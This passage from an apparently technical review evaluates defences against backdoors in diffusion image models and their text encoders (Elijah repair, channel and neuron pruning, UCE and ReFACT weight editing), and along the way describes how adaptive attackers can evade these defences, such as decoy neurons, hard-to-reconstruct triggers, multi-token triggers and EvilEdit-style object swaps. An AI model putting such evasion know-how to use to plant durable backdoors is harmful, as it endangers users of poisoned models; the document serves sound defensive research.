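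The comparison of real with generated pictures covered three BadDiffusion models. The curves for attack success rate and SSIM coincided, and those for FID were similar. The method also removed a backdoor from an inpainting model, which still filled in missing parts of pictures almost as well as before.

### Attackers who know about the repair

An attacker who knows how Elijah works could try to plant a backdoor that it can't detect or remove. An and colleagues tried two such attacks themselves, and both failed to produce a working backdoor.

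In one attack, the attacker added Elijah's removal loss to the backdoor training loss. The two losses conflict because the removal loss penalises the trigger offset that the attack needs. Suppressing the offset at the first step also suppressed the backdoor.

The other attack exploited the fact that Elijah examines only step $T$. The attacker trained that step with the clean loss alone and introduced the trigger offset from step $T-1$ onwards. According to An and colleagues, this failed because the clean first step didn't give the next step the shifted input it needed. This explanation seems incomplete, because if the first step subtracts only about 2% of the predicted noise, nearly all of the trigger should remain at the second. An and colleagues give no figures for this attack, so it is hard to tell whether the idea can't work or their version needed more tuning.

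These failures are decent evidence that an attacker can't simply train away the offset at the first step and keep a BadDiffusion-style backdoor. But an attacker who knows about Elijah could leave the offset in place and choose a trigger that is hard to reconstruct. Truong and Le's tests with the larger stop sign and similar triggers show that this is possible, so the failures don't establish that Elijah withstands the strongest attackers who know about it.

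### A later test with mixed results

The 2025 benchmark *BackdoorDM* tested Elijah's repair on four attacks, all on CIFAR-10 with a picture of a cat as the target. One of them, InviBackdoor, postdates Elijah and optimises its trigger to be hard to see. The benchmark measured the MSE between triggered images and the target, which should rise after a successful repair:

| Attack | MSE before | MSE after | FID before | FID after |
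|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.36 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.16 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.11 | 19.7 | 31.4 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.2 | 18.9 |

The BadDiffusion result agrees with An and colleagues' findings. The repaired model's MSE of 0.36 matches what the benchmark measured for an unrepaired BadDiffusion model with the DDIM sampler, on which this backdoor works poorly. The repair therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect, and FID rose by only 2%.

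For VillanDiffusion, the MSE rose less than half as much. Some triggered images may still have shown the cat, or all of them may still have partly resembled it, and the average MSE isn't enough to tell which.

The benchmark and the original results conflict most clearly on TrojDiff. An and colleagues reported complete removal and an FID increase of 3% to 4%, but in the benchmark the MSE hardly changed and FID rose by 59%. TrojDiff adds no trigger offset to the predicted noise, which would leave the trigger loss little to correct and may partly explain the benchmark result, though the same would apply to the original experiments, where SSIM to the target fell by 96%. Differences in the reconstructed triggers or the training settings may also matter, and the benchmark used only one combination of trigger and target for each attack.

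The InviBackdoor result shows why a defender can't judge a repair by clean images alone. FID on clean images fell by two thirds, presumably because the attack had degraded the model and the extra clean training helped, but the triggered images stayed as close to the target as before.

*BackdoorDM* describes the performance of current defences as limited. It reports far fewer experiments than An and colleagues did, but they come from a separate group and include an attack that Elijah's designers had not seen. The near-perfect averages from 2023 are best read as results for particular triggers and settings.

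### How the repair depends on the reconstructed trigger

Elijah's repair applies only to noise triggers, because it works by adding a pattern to the starting noise. A trigger word in a prompt leaves that noise unchanged. The repair also relies on the inversion step's assumption that the offset is a simple multiple of the trigger.

Jiang and colleagues describe Elijah as limited to attacks with one fixed target image, but none of its three losses depends on the target. The restriction comes from the detection step because, as Mo and colleagues object, TrojDiff's more varied targets may not look alike enough to raise suspicion. A defender who already suspected the model could still run the repair, but An and colleagues' results for single target images don't show how well it would work against varied targets.

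Elijah normally repairs only the models it flags, so a backdoor it misses stays in place. An and colleagues reported detection accuracy close to 100%, but Truong and Le's later tests found much lower rates. With the attackers' default triggers, Elijah detected 89% of the models backdoored by BadDiffusion, 43% for TrojDiff and 12% for VillanDiffusion. With harder triggers, the figures were 25%, 16% and 8%. Repairing every downloaded model would avoid this problem but would do some unnecessary damage to clean ones.

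Even after a correct detection, the repair trains the network on a different pattern from the attacker's. In Mo and colleagues' tests on BadDiffusion, the two patterns were about 33 units apart on average. Along the line between them, the random noise has a standard deviation of only 1, so noise centred on one hardly overlaps with noise centred on the other. The repair therefore includes almost no inputs like the attacker's, and it removes the backdoor only if correcting the network's response to the reconstructed pattern also corrects its response to the attacker's.

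A more accurate trigger should make the repair less dependent on this kind of generalisation. The triggers from TERD and PureDiffusion could replace $\tau$ in Elijah's losses without any other change. This is most worth trying for triggers like the large stop sign, where Elijah would otherwise train against a pattern that doesn't activate the backdoor at all. But Mo and colleagues, like Truong and Le, tested only reconstruction and detection, not repair.

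Mo and colleagues use their reconstructed trigger to filter the starting noise instead. For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, the filter rejects any noise that lies closer to the trigger than to zero. It correctly sorted all the clean and triggered noise in their tests, and *BackdoorDM* also measured 100% accuracy for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. A company that runs an image service could use the filter without losing image quality. The backdoor stays in the weights, though, so anyone who runs the model without the filter is still exposed.

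## Pruning channels, neurons and attention heads

Pruning deletes parts of a network. If a backdoor depends on a few units that ordinary image generation hardly uses, a defender can remove those units and then briefly train the rest to compensate. The method comes from work on image classifiers. On diffusion models, it has worked well against some backdoors and failed against others.

### Idle neurons in classifiers

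*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that some neurons in backdoored classifiers output almost nothing on clean inputs but become active when the trigger is present. To look for these neurons without knowing the trigger, a defender can run the network on clean data and record each neuron's average output. The defender then removes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data falls by a set amount.

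The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them doesn't affect accuracy or ASR. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them sharply lowers ASR while accuracy holds steady. The defender then begins to remove neurons needed for clean inputs, and stops when accuracy drops. Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer of three networks until accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. ASR fell from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

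Liu and colleagues also found a way around their own pruning defence. The attacker first prunes the idle neurons, trains the smaller network on poisoned data, and then puts the idle neurons back as decoys. The backdoor therefore shares its neurons with the normal task. When they pruned a face recognition network built this way, the attack success rate did not drop until clean accuracy was below 23%.

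Fine-tuning on clean data after pruning countered this attack. Clean inputs activate the shared neurons, so fine-tuning changes them, whereas a fully idle neuron receives no gradient and stays unchanged. The combination, called fine-pruning, reduced ASR under the decoy attack to zero for faces and speech and to 37% for traffic signs.

### Why a denoising network is a harder case

A diffusion model uses the same weights at every denoising step, from pure noise to a nearly finished image. A channel (one of the feature maps a convolutional layer outputs, and the usual unit of pruning) may be barely active at one step and essential at another. Its average activity is therefore a poor guide to whether pruning it would harm the model.

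The backdoor also requires less unusual behaviour than one in a classifier, which must give triggered inputs a different label. Under BadDiffusion, the network still predicts the noise in a triggered input and only adds about half of the trigger to its prediction, so most of the computation is probably the same with and without the trigger. Liu and colleagues' networks also all used ReLU, an activation function that outputs exactly zero for negative inputs. Diffusion U-Nets usually have smoother activation functions, which leave few channels completely idle.

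Pruning can fail even in classifiers when the backdoor and clean inputs use the same neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The poisoned examples keep their correct labels, and the network learns the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean inputs. Pruning the least active neurons left ASR unchanged in three tests and lowered it by at most 28 percentage points in the others, though the largest drops had large margins of error.

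The classifier defence in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) learns which components serve only the backdoor and which serve only the clean task, and leaves components that serve both unpruned. This helps if some components serve mainly the backdoor. The best evidence that this can be true of diffusion models comes from Diff-Cleanse.

### Scoring channels with a reconstructed trigger

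The second stage of Diff-Cleanse uses the trigger that the first stage reconstructed. Jiang and colleagues estimate how much each channel matters to clean denoising and to triggered denoising, then prune the channels where the two estimates differ most.

They begin with two sets of noised inputs, one with the trigger and one without. Since the defender doesn't know the attacker's coefficients, Jiang and colleagues keep the ordinary ones for picture and noise, and increase the trigger's share in a straight line from almost 0 at the first noising step to 1 at the last. For both sets, they compute the squared error between the network's prediction and the actual noise. The trigger offset makes a backdoored network's error on triggered inputs large, and the weights that produce the offset should have large gradients. (This explanation fits BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion better than TrojDiff,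 which trains no offset.)

The most direct way to measure a channel's importance would be to delete it and compute the error again, but this would take a separate run for every channel. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the effect of setting a single weight $\theta_k$ to zero from the gradient alone:

$$L(\theta\text{ with }\theta_k=0)-L(\theta)\approx-\theta_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_k}$$

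A channel's score adds up the sizes of these effects over all of its weights, after summing the gradients over the denoising steps:

$$I(\theta_i)=\sum_k\left|\theta_{ik}\sum_{t>950}\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial\theta_{ik}}\right|$$

The method uses only the noisiest 50 or so of the 1,000 steps. At those steps the trigger is close to full strength and, on the standard schedule, the image has a weight of only about 1%, so it hardly matters that the defender doesn't have the attacker's target image. Other cutoffs worked as well, and Jiang and colleagues chose 950 because it saves computation.

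Suppose that a layer has two channels with two weights each (all of the numbers are invented):

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5, −0.2 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| Gradients on clean inputs | 0.1, 0.2 | 1.0, −1.5 |
| Gradients on triggered inputs | 2.0, −1.5 | 1.5, −2.0 |
| Clean score | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 |
| Triggered score | 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 |
| Difference | 1.21 | 0.7 |

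Channel B has the higher triggered score, but clean images depend on it too. Channel A has the larger difference, so the method removes A first.

The estimate is rough because a first-order expansion is accurate only for small changes, and setting a weight to zero is often a large one. A well-trained network is also close to a minimum of its clean loss, where the gradients average out to nearly zero. The clean score can therefore miss a channel whose removal would do real damage, and Jiang and colleagues computed it from batches of only 16 images. The later fine-tuning has to make up for these mistakes.

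Diff-Cleanse deletes the selected channels, which makes each layer slightly narrower. Jiang and colleagues also tried setting the trigger-sensitive channels to zero instead of deleting them. In a BadDiffusion model, this altered the backdoor without removing it, and the model even generated the target image from clean noise. Backdoors also tended to return during fine-tuning after this kind of pruning. They prune the same percentage of channels in every layer because the best percentage varied a lot between attacks when they pruned only the deep layers.

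The pruned network $\theta'$ then trains for 40 passes over images that the suspect model generated itself. Its loss has two terms:

$$L=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t)\rVert^2+\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary diffusion loss. The second keeps the pruned network close to the clean predictions of the unpruned one, $\theta$. Elijah's clean loss makes a similar comparison on pure noise, whereas Diff-Cleanse compares the two networks on noised images from throughout the diffusion process. In a test on some of the models, the second term reduced the damage to image quality. FID rose by 2.6 to 6.3 points with the ordinary loss alone and by 1.9 to 4.2 points with both terms, while the change in ASR was the same.

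Neither term uses the trigger, so the pruning has to remove the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning alone barely lowered ASR in An and colleagues' tests, so it is unlikely to be what removes the backdoor here.

### What Diff-Cleanse removed and what it cost

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with Diff-Pruning, which its developers designed to make diffusion models smaller. Diff-Pruning removes the channels that contribute least to clean generation and doesn't use a trigger at all. The table shows the average changes after repair, with ASR measured on the attacker's real trigger:

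| Attack and model | FID, Diff-Pruning | FID, Diff-Cleanse | ASR, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | +8.4 | +3.5 | −1.00 |
| BadDiffusion, celebrity faces | +8.0 | +3.1 | −1.00 |
| VillanDiffusion, differential-equation samplers, CIFAR-10 | +4.4 | +2.8 | −0.96 |
| VillanDiffusion, differential-equation samplers, celebrity faces | +6.8 | +4.0 | −0.93 |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based model, CIFAR-10 | +7.9 | +3.6 | −0.94 |
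| VillanDiffusion, latent model, celebrity faces | +6.5 | +3.8 | −0.96 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDPM sampler | +6.4 | +4.1 | −1.00 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDIM sampler | +8.5 | +2.8 | −0.91 |
| TrojDiff, celebrity faces, DDPM sampler | +5.5 | +3.2 | −0.89 |
| TrojDiff, celebrity faces, DDIM sampler | +7.0 | +4.0 | −0.78 |

The ASR results are the same for both methods, probably because Jiang and colleagues used the smallest pruning percentage that removed the backdoor in each case. The methods therefore differ only in how much they had to prune. Diff-Cleanse had to remove 1% to 2% of the channels in each layer. Diff-Pruning had to remove 5% in latent models, 7% in the other face models and 13% in the DDPM and score-based models trained on CIFAR-10.

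Removing 2% of the channels with Diff-Pruning left both the clean images and the backdoor largely intact. This resembles the start of pruning in Liu and colleagues' classifiers, where the first neurons removed served neither clean classification nor the backdoor. The result is also a useful control, since it shows that removing 2% of the channels doesn't destroy a backdoor unless they are the right ones. A test with randomly chosen channels would have helped too.

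Jiang and colleagues report changes in ASR but don't tabulate the starting rates. A change of −0.78 could mean a fall from 78% to zero, or from 100% to 22%, which would leave a usable backdoor. The first is more likely, because they report that both methods can remove the backdoor fully. Their classifier for the face images was also right only about 80% of the time, so when the target is a class of faces, the measured rate could start well below 100% even if the backdoor always worked.

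The average ASR change of −1.00 for TrojDiff is puzzling because its CIFAR-10 targets included horses, which make up a tenth of that dataset. A perfectly repaired model should still draw a horse about one time in ten, so ASR for this target should end near 10%. Either the repaired models did not make ordinary pictures from triggered noise, or the average doesn't include this target. Measuring ASB would have shown which explanation is correct.

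The way the experimenters chose the pruning percentage is a bigger problem in practice, because a defender can't measure ASR and would have to fix a percentage in advance without knowing whether it is enough. Pruning 1% to 2% was enough for every model in these tests, so 2% looks like a reasonable default for noise triggers of this kind, but the tests don't show how much margin it leaves.

Repairing the CIFAR-10 models took about one minute of scoring and pruning on a single V100 graphics processor and about 40 minutes of fine-tuning, compared with 18 to 51 hours to train the backdoored models.

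Jiang and colleagues also tested an attacker who anticipates the defence. They added a term to the backdoor training loss that penalises the difference between the network's outputs on clean and triggered inputs, which should make the channels behind the backdoor harder to identify. With a weight of 0.1, training failed. With weights of 0.001 and 0.01, the backdoor worked, but Diff-Cleanse detected and removed it, raising FID by 3.8 and 3.0 points respectively. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the test used one trigger and one target, and the added term works against the backdoor, which depends on those outputs differing. Jiang and colleagues did not test an attacker who follows Liu and colleagues' recipe and trains the backdoor into the channels most important to clean generation.

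Guided pruning has been less successful in classifiers. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports a test of pruning guided by a reconstruction of the trigger's effect on internal activations. ASR was still 70% for one attack on CIFAR-10 and 56% for another on traffic signs, and fine-tuning afterwards often raised it again.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

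Diff-Cleanse depends on trigger inversion. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) instead describes ANP, a method for classifiers that needs only clean data. Wu and Wang found that small, deliberately harmful changes to a network's neurons damage a backdoored classifier more than a clean one. Under these changes, the backdoored classifier also tends to output the attacker's label even without the trigger. They attribute this to the changes activating neurons that normally stay dormant until the trigger appears.

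ANP gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, which scales the neuron's weights $w$. It then looks for masks that keep the network accurate on clean data even under the most harmful changes $\delta$ and $\xi$ to the weights and biases:

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi|\le e}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, $\odot$ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the same number, $e$ limits the size of the changes, and $\alpha$ balances accuracy against resistance to those changes. Training alternates between making the changes more harmful and adjusting the masks. After training, ANP prunes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold. A standard ResNet-18 classifier has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to learn and 500 clean images are enough. On average across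 six attacks on CIFAR-10, ANP reduced ASR by 96 percentage points and accuracy by 1.5 points, while Fine-Pruning reduced ASR by 76 points and accuracy by 2.0.

ANP doesn't carry over easily to diffusion models. In the 2022 BadDiffusion experiments, scaling the neurons proportionally made the gradients explode, so the changes had to be absolute instead. The experiments used ANP only for detection, to see whether a perturbed model would produce the target image without the trigger. The results were unstable and depended heavily on the learning rate.

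Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, applied the adapted method as a repair to a diffusion model that cleans pictures before they reach a classifier. The model adds a little noise to each picture and then removes it, which should also remove any faint pattern added to fool the classifier. Their attack, DIFF2, trains the model to leave one such pattern, the trigger, in the pictures it cleans. The attack succeeds when the classifier outputs the attacker's label.

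ANP weakened the backdoor only by ruining the model, even though the defender had the full clean dataset. At a learning rate of 0.00005, ASR fell below 20% only as the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures fell below 25%, compared with 89% for a clean diffusion model. At a learning rate of 0.0002, ASR was almost zero, but accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor being entangled with normal denoising, so that pruning one harms the other. The attack's design supports this explanation. The network learns to denoise pictures with the trigger exactly as it denoises pictures without it, so there may be no separate function to remove. A BadDiffusion backdoor could well be easier to separate, because it adds an offset that normal denoising never needs. The result is therefore stronger evidence about DIFF2 than about diffusion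 backdoors in general. Better tuning might also have helped, since the method is sensitive to the learning rate.

### Pruning a text-to-image model

The evidence on text triggers is more limited. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* includes a pruning test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The attack, SemBD, plants its meaning-based trigger in the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers.

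| Pruning ratio | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.8 | 25.3 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 27.1 | 24.5 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 27.2 | 24.1 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 29.5 | 21.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 47.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 35.5 | 20.6 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 64.5 | 16.4 |

ASR was still 97% at a pruning ratio of 0.3. It reached zero at 0.5, but by then FID had doubled and images no longer matched their prompts well. A model that damaged would have trouble generating any image, including the attacker's target, so the zero ASR is hardly a successful repair. The scores also improved between 0.5 and 0.7, when heavier pruning should have made them worse, which suggests that the figures at high ratios are noisy.

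This was a simple version of the defence. The main text cites Fine-Pruning but reports no fine-tuning after pruning. Fine-tuning might have recovered some quality at a ratio of 0.4. The pruning also used no information about the trigger, whereas Diff-Cleanse used its reconstructed trigger to find the right 1% or 2% of channels. A defender who knew some triggered prompts could compute the same Taylor scores for a text-to-image model.

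Even then, pruning may be a poor way to remove a backdoor from the value matrix $W_V$. Each row of the matrix produces one number in a token's value vector. To turn the trigger's vector into the target's, an attacker generally has to make small changes to many rows. Those rows also help produce the value vectors of every ordinary word, so deleting them would remove much more than the backdoor.

### Attention heads

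An attention layer usually has several parallel heads, each with its own slice of the query, key and value matrices, so each can attend to different tokens. Heads are natural units to prune, and some networks perform nearly as well with one removed. A brief literature search found no test of head pruning as a repair for a backdoored text encoder, U-Net or diffusion transformer (a newer design that replaces the U-Net with attention layers). Diff-Cleanse tested channel pruning in models without text prompts, and the SemBD test did not examine heads separately.

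The closest work uses head pruning for an attack. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) removes each head of a transformer classifier in turn, measures the accuracy without it, and plants a backdoor in place of the least important one. A defender who ran the same search might find the replaced head, because clean accuracy should barely depend on it. The search would not help against an attacker who trained the whole text encoder, as in *Rickrolling the Artist*, since that backdoor could involve many heads that the encoder also needs for ordinary prompts.

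Newer models would also give a defender more places to search. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, and *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) shows that the number an attacker must compromise depends on the attack's goal. Replacing one object often took a single encoder, changing the style took two, and overriding the whole prompt took all three. The attack changed less than 0.2% of the parameters, but these need not be concentrated in a few heads, so the small share does not necessarily make pruning easier.

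## Editing text-encoder and cross-attention weights directly

A defender who has already located a text trigger can calculate new weights that make the trigger act like an empty prompt. Ideally, the model then draws the rest of the prompt as if the trigger weren't there. The edit changes how a matrix responds to one particular vector, so it can be much narrower than deleting a row of the value matrix, which affects every word in a prompt. The calculation needs no training images and takes about a minute at most.

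Researchers have mainly tested two weight-editing methods for removing backdoors, both designed for other tasks. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) removes artists' styles and other unwanted content from a model, and ReFACT updates facts, such as who the US president is.

### Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices, $c_i$ the vector of a word to edit, and $v_i^*$ the output that the word should have afterwards. A second set of words, with vectors $c_j$, should keep their old outputs. UCE looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

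$$\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

To make a trigger act like an empty prompt, the defender sets $v_i^*=W_{\text{old}}c_0$, where $c_0$ is the text encoder's vector for the empty prompt. The minimum has an exact formula, so no gradient descent is necessary:

$$W=\Big(\sum_i v_i^*c_i^T+\sum_j W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^T+\sum_j c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

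The defender applies this formula separately to the key and value matrices of each layer. If a word or phrase has several tokens, UCE edits the response to the last token.

The formula works only if the second bracket has an inverse. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each token's vector has 768 numbers, and one trigger plus a few protected words leave most of those dimensions unconstrained. *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) gives a version of the loss with an extra penalty, $\lambda\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$, which guarantees an inverse and discourages unnecessary changes to the weights.

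A two-dimensional example shows where side effects come from. Suppose that the old matrix is the identity, so every word's output equals its vector. The trigger is $(1,0)$ and the edit should send it to zero, which stands in for the empty prompt. The word $(0.8,0.6)$ is protected. Without the penalty, the formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1.33\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Word | Output before | Output after |
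|---|---|---|
| Trigger | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Protected word | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Unprotected word, similar to the trigger | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.07, 0.8) |
| Unprotected word, unrelated to the trigger | (0, 1) | (1.33, 1) |

The edit does exactly what the defender asked for, but it also changes the outputs for both unprotected words. The unrelated word's output changes most, even though the word has nothing in common with the trigger. Most of the protected word's output came from the direction that the edit suppressed, so the new matrix has to make up the missing 0.8 from the other direction to keep that output unchanged. This also adds to the output of every other word that uses that direction.

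With no protected word, the smallest edit that disables the trigger would leave the unrelated word unchanged but reduce $(0.8,0.6)$ to $(0,0.6)$. The penalty is a compromise, since with $\lambda=1$ and the protected word restored, the similar word moves only to $(0.47,0.8)$ but the trigger keeps about 60% of its old output.

A real model has many more dimensions, so a single edit conflicts with fewer other words. Gandikota and colleagues took a list of 1,000 artists and erased between 1 and 1,000 of their styles from Stable Diffusion while protecting the rest. FID was 14.5 for the original model, 14.4 after one erasure, 15.1 after 100, and 72.4 after 500. This suggests that erasing one trigger should do little harm to image quality, though later tests on backdoors didn't always confirm it.

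### ReFACT

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edits the text encoder, so the trigger's vectors change before they reach the U-Net. Each encoder layer contains a small network with two matrices. ReFACT changes the second matrix, $W$, in one layer, treating it as a lookup table in which an input vector (the key, $k$) retrieves an output vector (the value, $Wk$). These keys and values are separate from the ones in cross-attention.

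If $k^*$ is the trigger's key and $v^*$ the new value, the edited matrix is

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^T}{(C^{-1}k^*)^Tk^*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $v^*-Wk^*$ multiplied by

$$\frac{k^{*T}C^{-1}k}{k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*}$$

This fraction is 1 for the trigger and should be close to 0 for unrelated words. The matrix $C$, which Arad and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, records which directions are common among ordinary keys. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives those directions less weight, so the edit relies more on what is unusual about the trigger.

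The key $k^*$ is an average, over several prompts that contain the word, of the key at the word's last token. ReFACT uses gradient descent to find a value $v^*$ that brings the encoder's vector for the whole prompt close to that of the target prompt, and away from the word's old meaning and from unrelated captions. For a repair, the target prompt is empty.

Arad and colleagues tested ReFACT on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ordinary edits. It changed 0.24% of the parameters and barely affected FID (12.5, compared with 12.7 before). However, the edits also affected related words. On a dataset of everyday objects, 79% of the generations that the edit should have left unchanged were correct, compared with 96% for the unedited model. An edit to "cat" also changed "kitten". This spread is useful for updating a fact and might help a repair reach triggers similar to the one the defender found, but it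 could also damage generations for legitimate words.

### The T2IShield test

In 2024 Wang and colleagues, who developed the T2IShield defence, tested ReFACT and UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using 16 triggers with 100 prompts each. Eight triggers were accented or non-Latin characters from *Rickrolling the Artist*, which attacks the text encoder, and eight came from VillanDiffusion, which attacks the U-Net. Both edits mapped each trigger to an empty prompt, with ReFACT changing layer 7. On a consumer graphics card, ReFACT took 63 seconds and UCE took 5.

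Before repair, ASR was between 0.91 and 1.00 for every trigger. A higher ASB means that the triggered images are closer to the right ones:

| Trigger | ASR, UCE | ASR, ReFACT | ASB before | ASB, UCE | ASB, ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight characters (average) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| [Vendetta] | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| github | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
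| coffee | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| latte | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| anonymous | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| mignneko | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| kitty | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| [trigger] | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| **All 16 (average)** | **0.20** | **0.01** | **0.52** | **0.53** | **0.85** |

ReFACT cut the average ASR from 0.97 to 0.01 and raised ASB from 0.52 to 0.85. UCE failed completely on "coffee", "mignneko" and "kitty". For most of the other triggers, it stopped the target from appearing, but the images were hardly closer to the correct ones than before the repair. By ASR alone, UCE would look like a perfect repair for all eight characters.

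These results assume the defender has found the right trigger. The binary search sometimes misses it, so the full procedure would do somewhat worse.

Wang and colleagues suggest that UCE does badly because triggers are usually meaningless tokens, which are easier to represent in the text encoder than in cross-attention. The table doesn't support this well. The single characters are about as meaningless as a trigger can be, and UCE brought ASR to zero for all of them. Two of its three complete failures were on ordinary words, "coffee" and "kitty". Meaning made no visible difference to ASB either, which averaged 0.53 under UCE for both the characters and the five ordinary words in the table.

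The location of the backdoor better explains the first eight triggers. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, the poisoned encoder replaces the user's prompt before the vectors reach the cross-attention layers. UCE can make the attacker's vectors ineffective, which brings ASR to zero, but it can't recover the lost prompt. ReFACT edits the encoder, where the prompt information still exists.

VillanDiffusion needs another explanation because its encoder is clean. In the three complete failures, ASB stayed within 0.01 of its value before the edit, so the edit seems to have barely affected the backdoor. The trigger may also act through other tokens. The encoder passes information from each token to the ones after it, so the vectors that follow "coffee" also contain some information about the word. UCE changes the response to the trigger's own vector, whereas ReFACT changes the trigger partway through the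 encoder, early enough for later tokens to receive the edited version. This still doesn't explain why UCE worked on "anonymous" and not on "kitty". Chance differences between the backdoored models may partly explain it.

When ReFACT repairs a VillanDiffusion model, it stops the trigger word from producing the vectors that activate the backdoor, but it leaves the backdoor in the U-Net. The attacker's LoRA file still contains the backdoor, so the trigger would work again for anyone who loads that file with an unedited encoder.

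### A later test with longer triggers

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, tested the same two edits on different attacks and got rather different results. Their FID compares images from ordinary prompts with those of a clean model, so it shows directly how much damage the attack and the repair did:

| Attack and trigger | ASR before | ASR, ReFACT | ASR, UCE | FID before | FID, ReFACT | FID, UCE |
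|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, an invisible character | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 128.5 |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 46.7 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful dog" | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 36.3 | 36.8 | 112.4 |
| Personalised fine-tuning, "<dog-toy>" | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 73.3 |

ReFACT hardly affected clean images, but it removed only the backdoor with a single-token trigger. UCE removed three of the four backdoors but tripled FID in two of those cases.

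Wang, Gu and colleagues attribute ReFACT's failures to triggers with several tokens. This fits the method, which changes the encoder's response at one token. In "I like this photo.", the words before that token keep their original vectors, since a token's vector in this encoder doesn't depend on later tokens. But the number of tokens can't be the whole reason, because "Mignneko" also consists of several tokens and ReFACT reduced its ASR to zero in the T2IShield test. A backdoor trained on a whole sentence may respond to each of several familiar words, while one trained on an invented word may respond only to its pieces in combination.

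UCE's damage is harder to reconcile with Gandikota and colleagues' results, where a single erasure left FID unchanged. They protected hundreds of other artists' names. A repair with few or no protected words would leave many more words free to change, as in the two-dimensional example. The clean prompts in the "beautiful dog" test didn't mention dogs, so the damage spread well beyond the trigger and closely related words. A defender who uses UCE should therefore protect a long and varied list of words, and check ordinary prompts afterwards.

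### Triggers with a legitimate meaning

Making a trigger act like an empty prompt is harmless if nobody would otherwise use that trigger. But if the trigger is "coffee", the repaired model may no longer be able to draw coffee. ASB doesn't measure this loss because the reference image comes from a prompt without the trigger, so a model that ignores "coffee" would score well. In the T2IShield test, "coffee" had ReFACT's highest ASB among the VillanDiffusion triggers. Detecting the loss would require a separate test, in which the model is prompted for a cup of coffee and the image is checked for one.

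The problem is most serious when a backdoor replaces one object with another. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) plants such backdoors with the same kind of calculation that UCE uses to erase concepts. The calculation takes about a second and changes 2.2% of the parameters. The trigger might be "beautiful cat" and the target "gun", with a list of protected words to keep "beautiful" and "cat" working normally when they appear separately. In another example, "stop sign" produces a speed limit sign, which could be dangerous if someone used the images to train a traffic sign recognition system.

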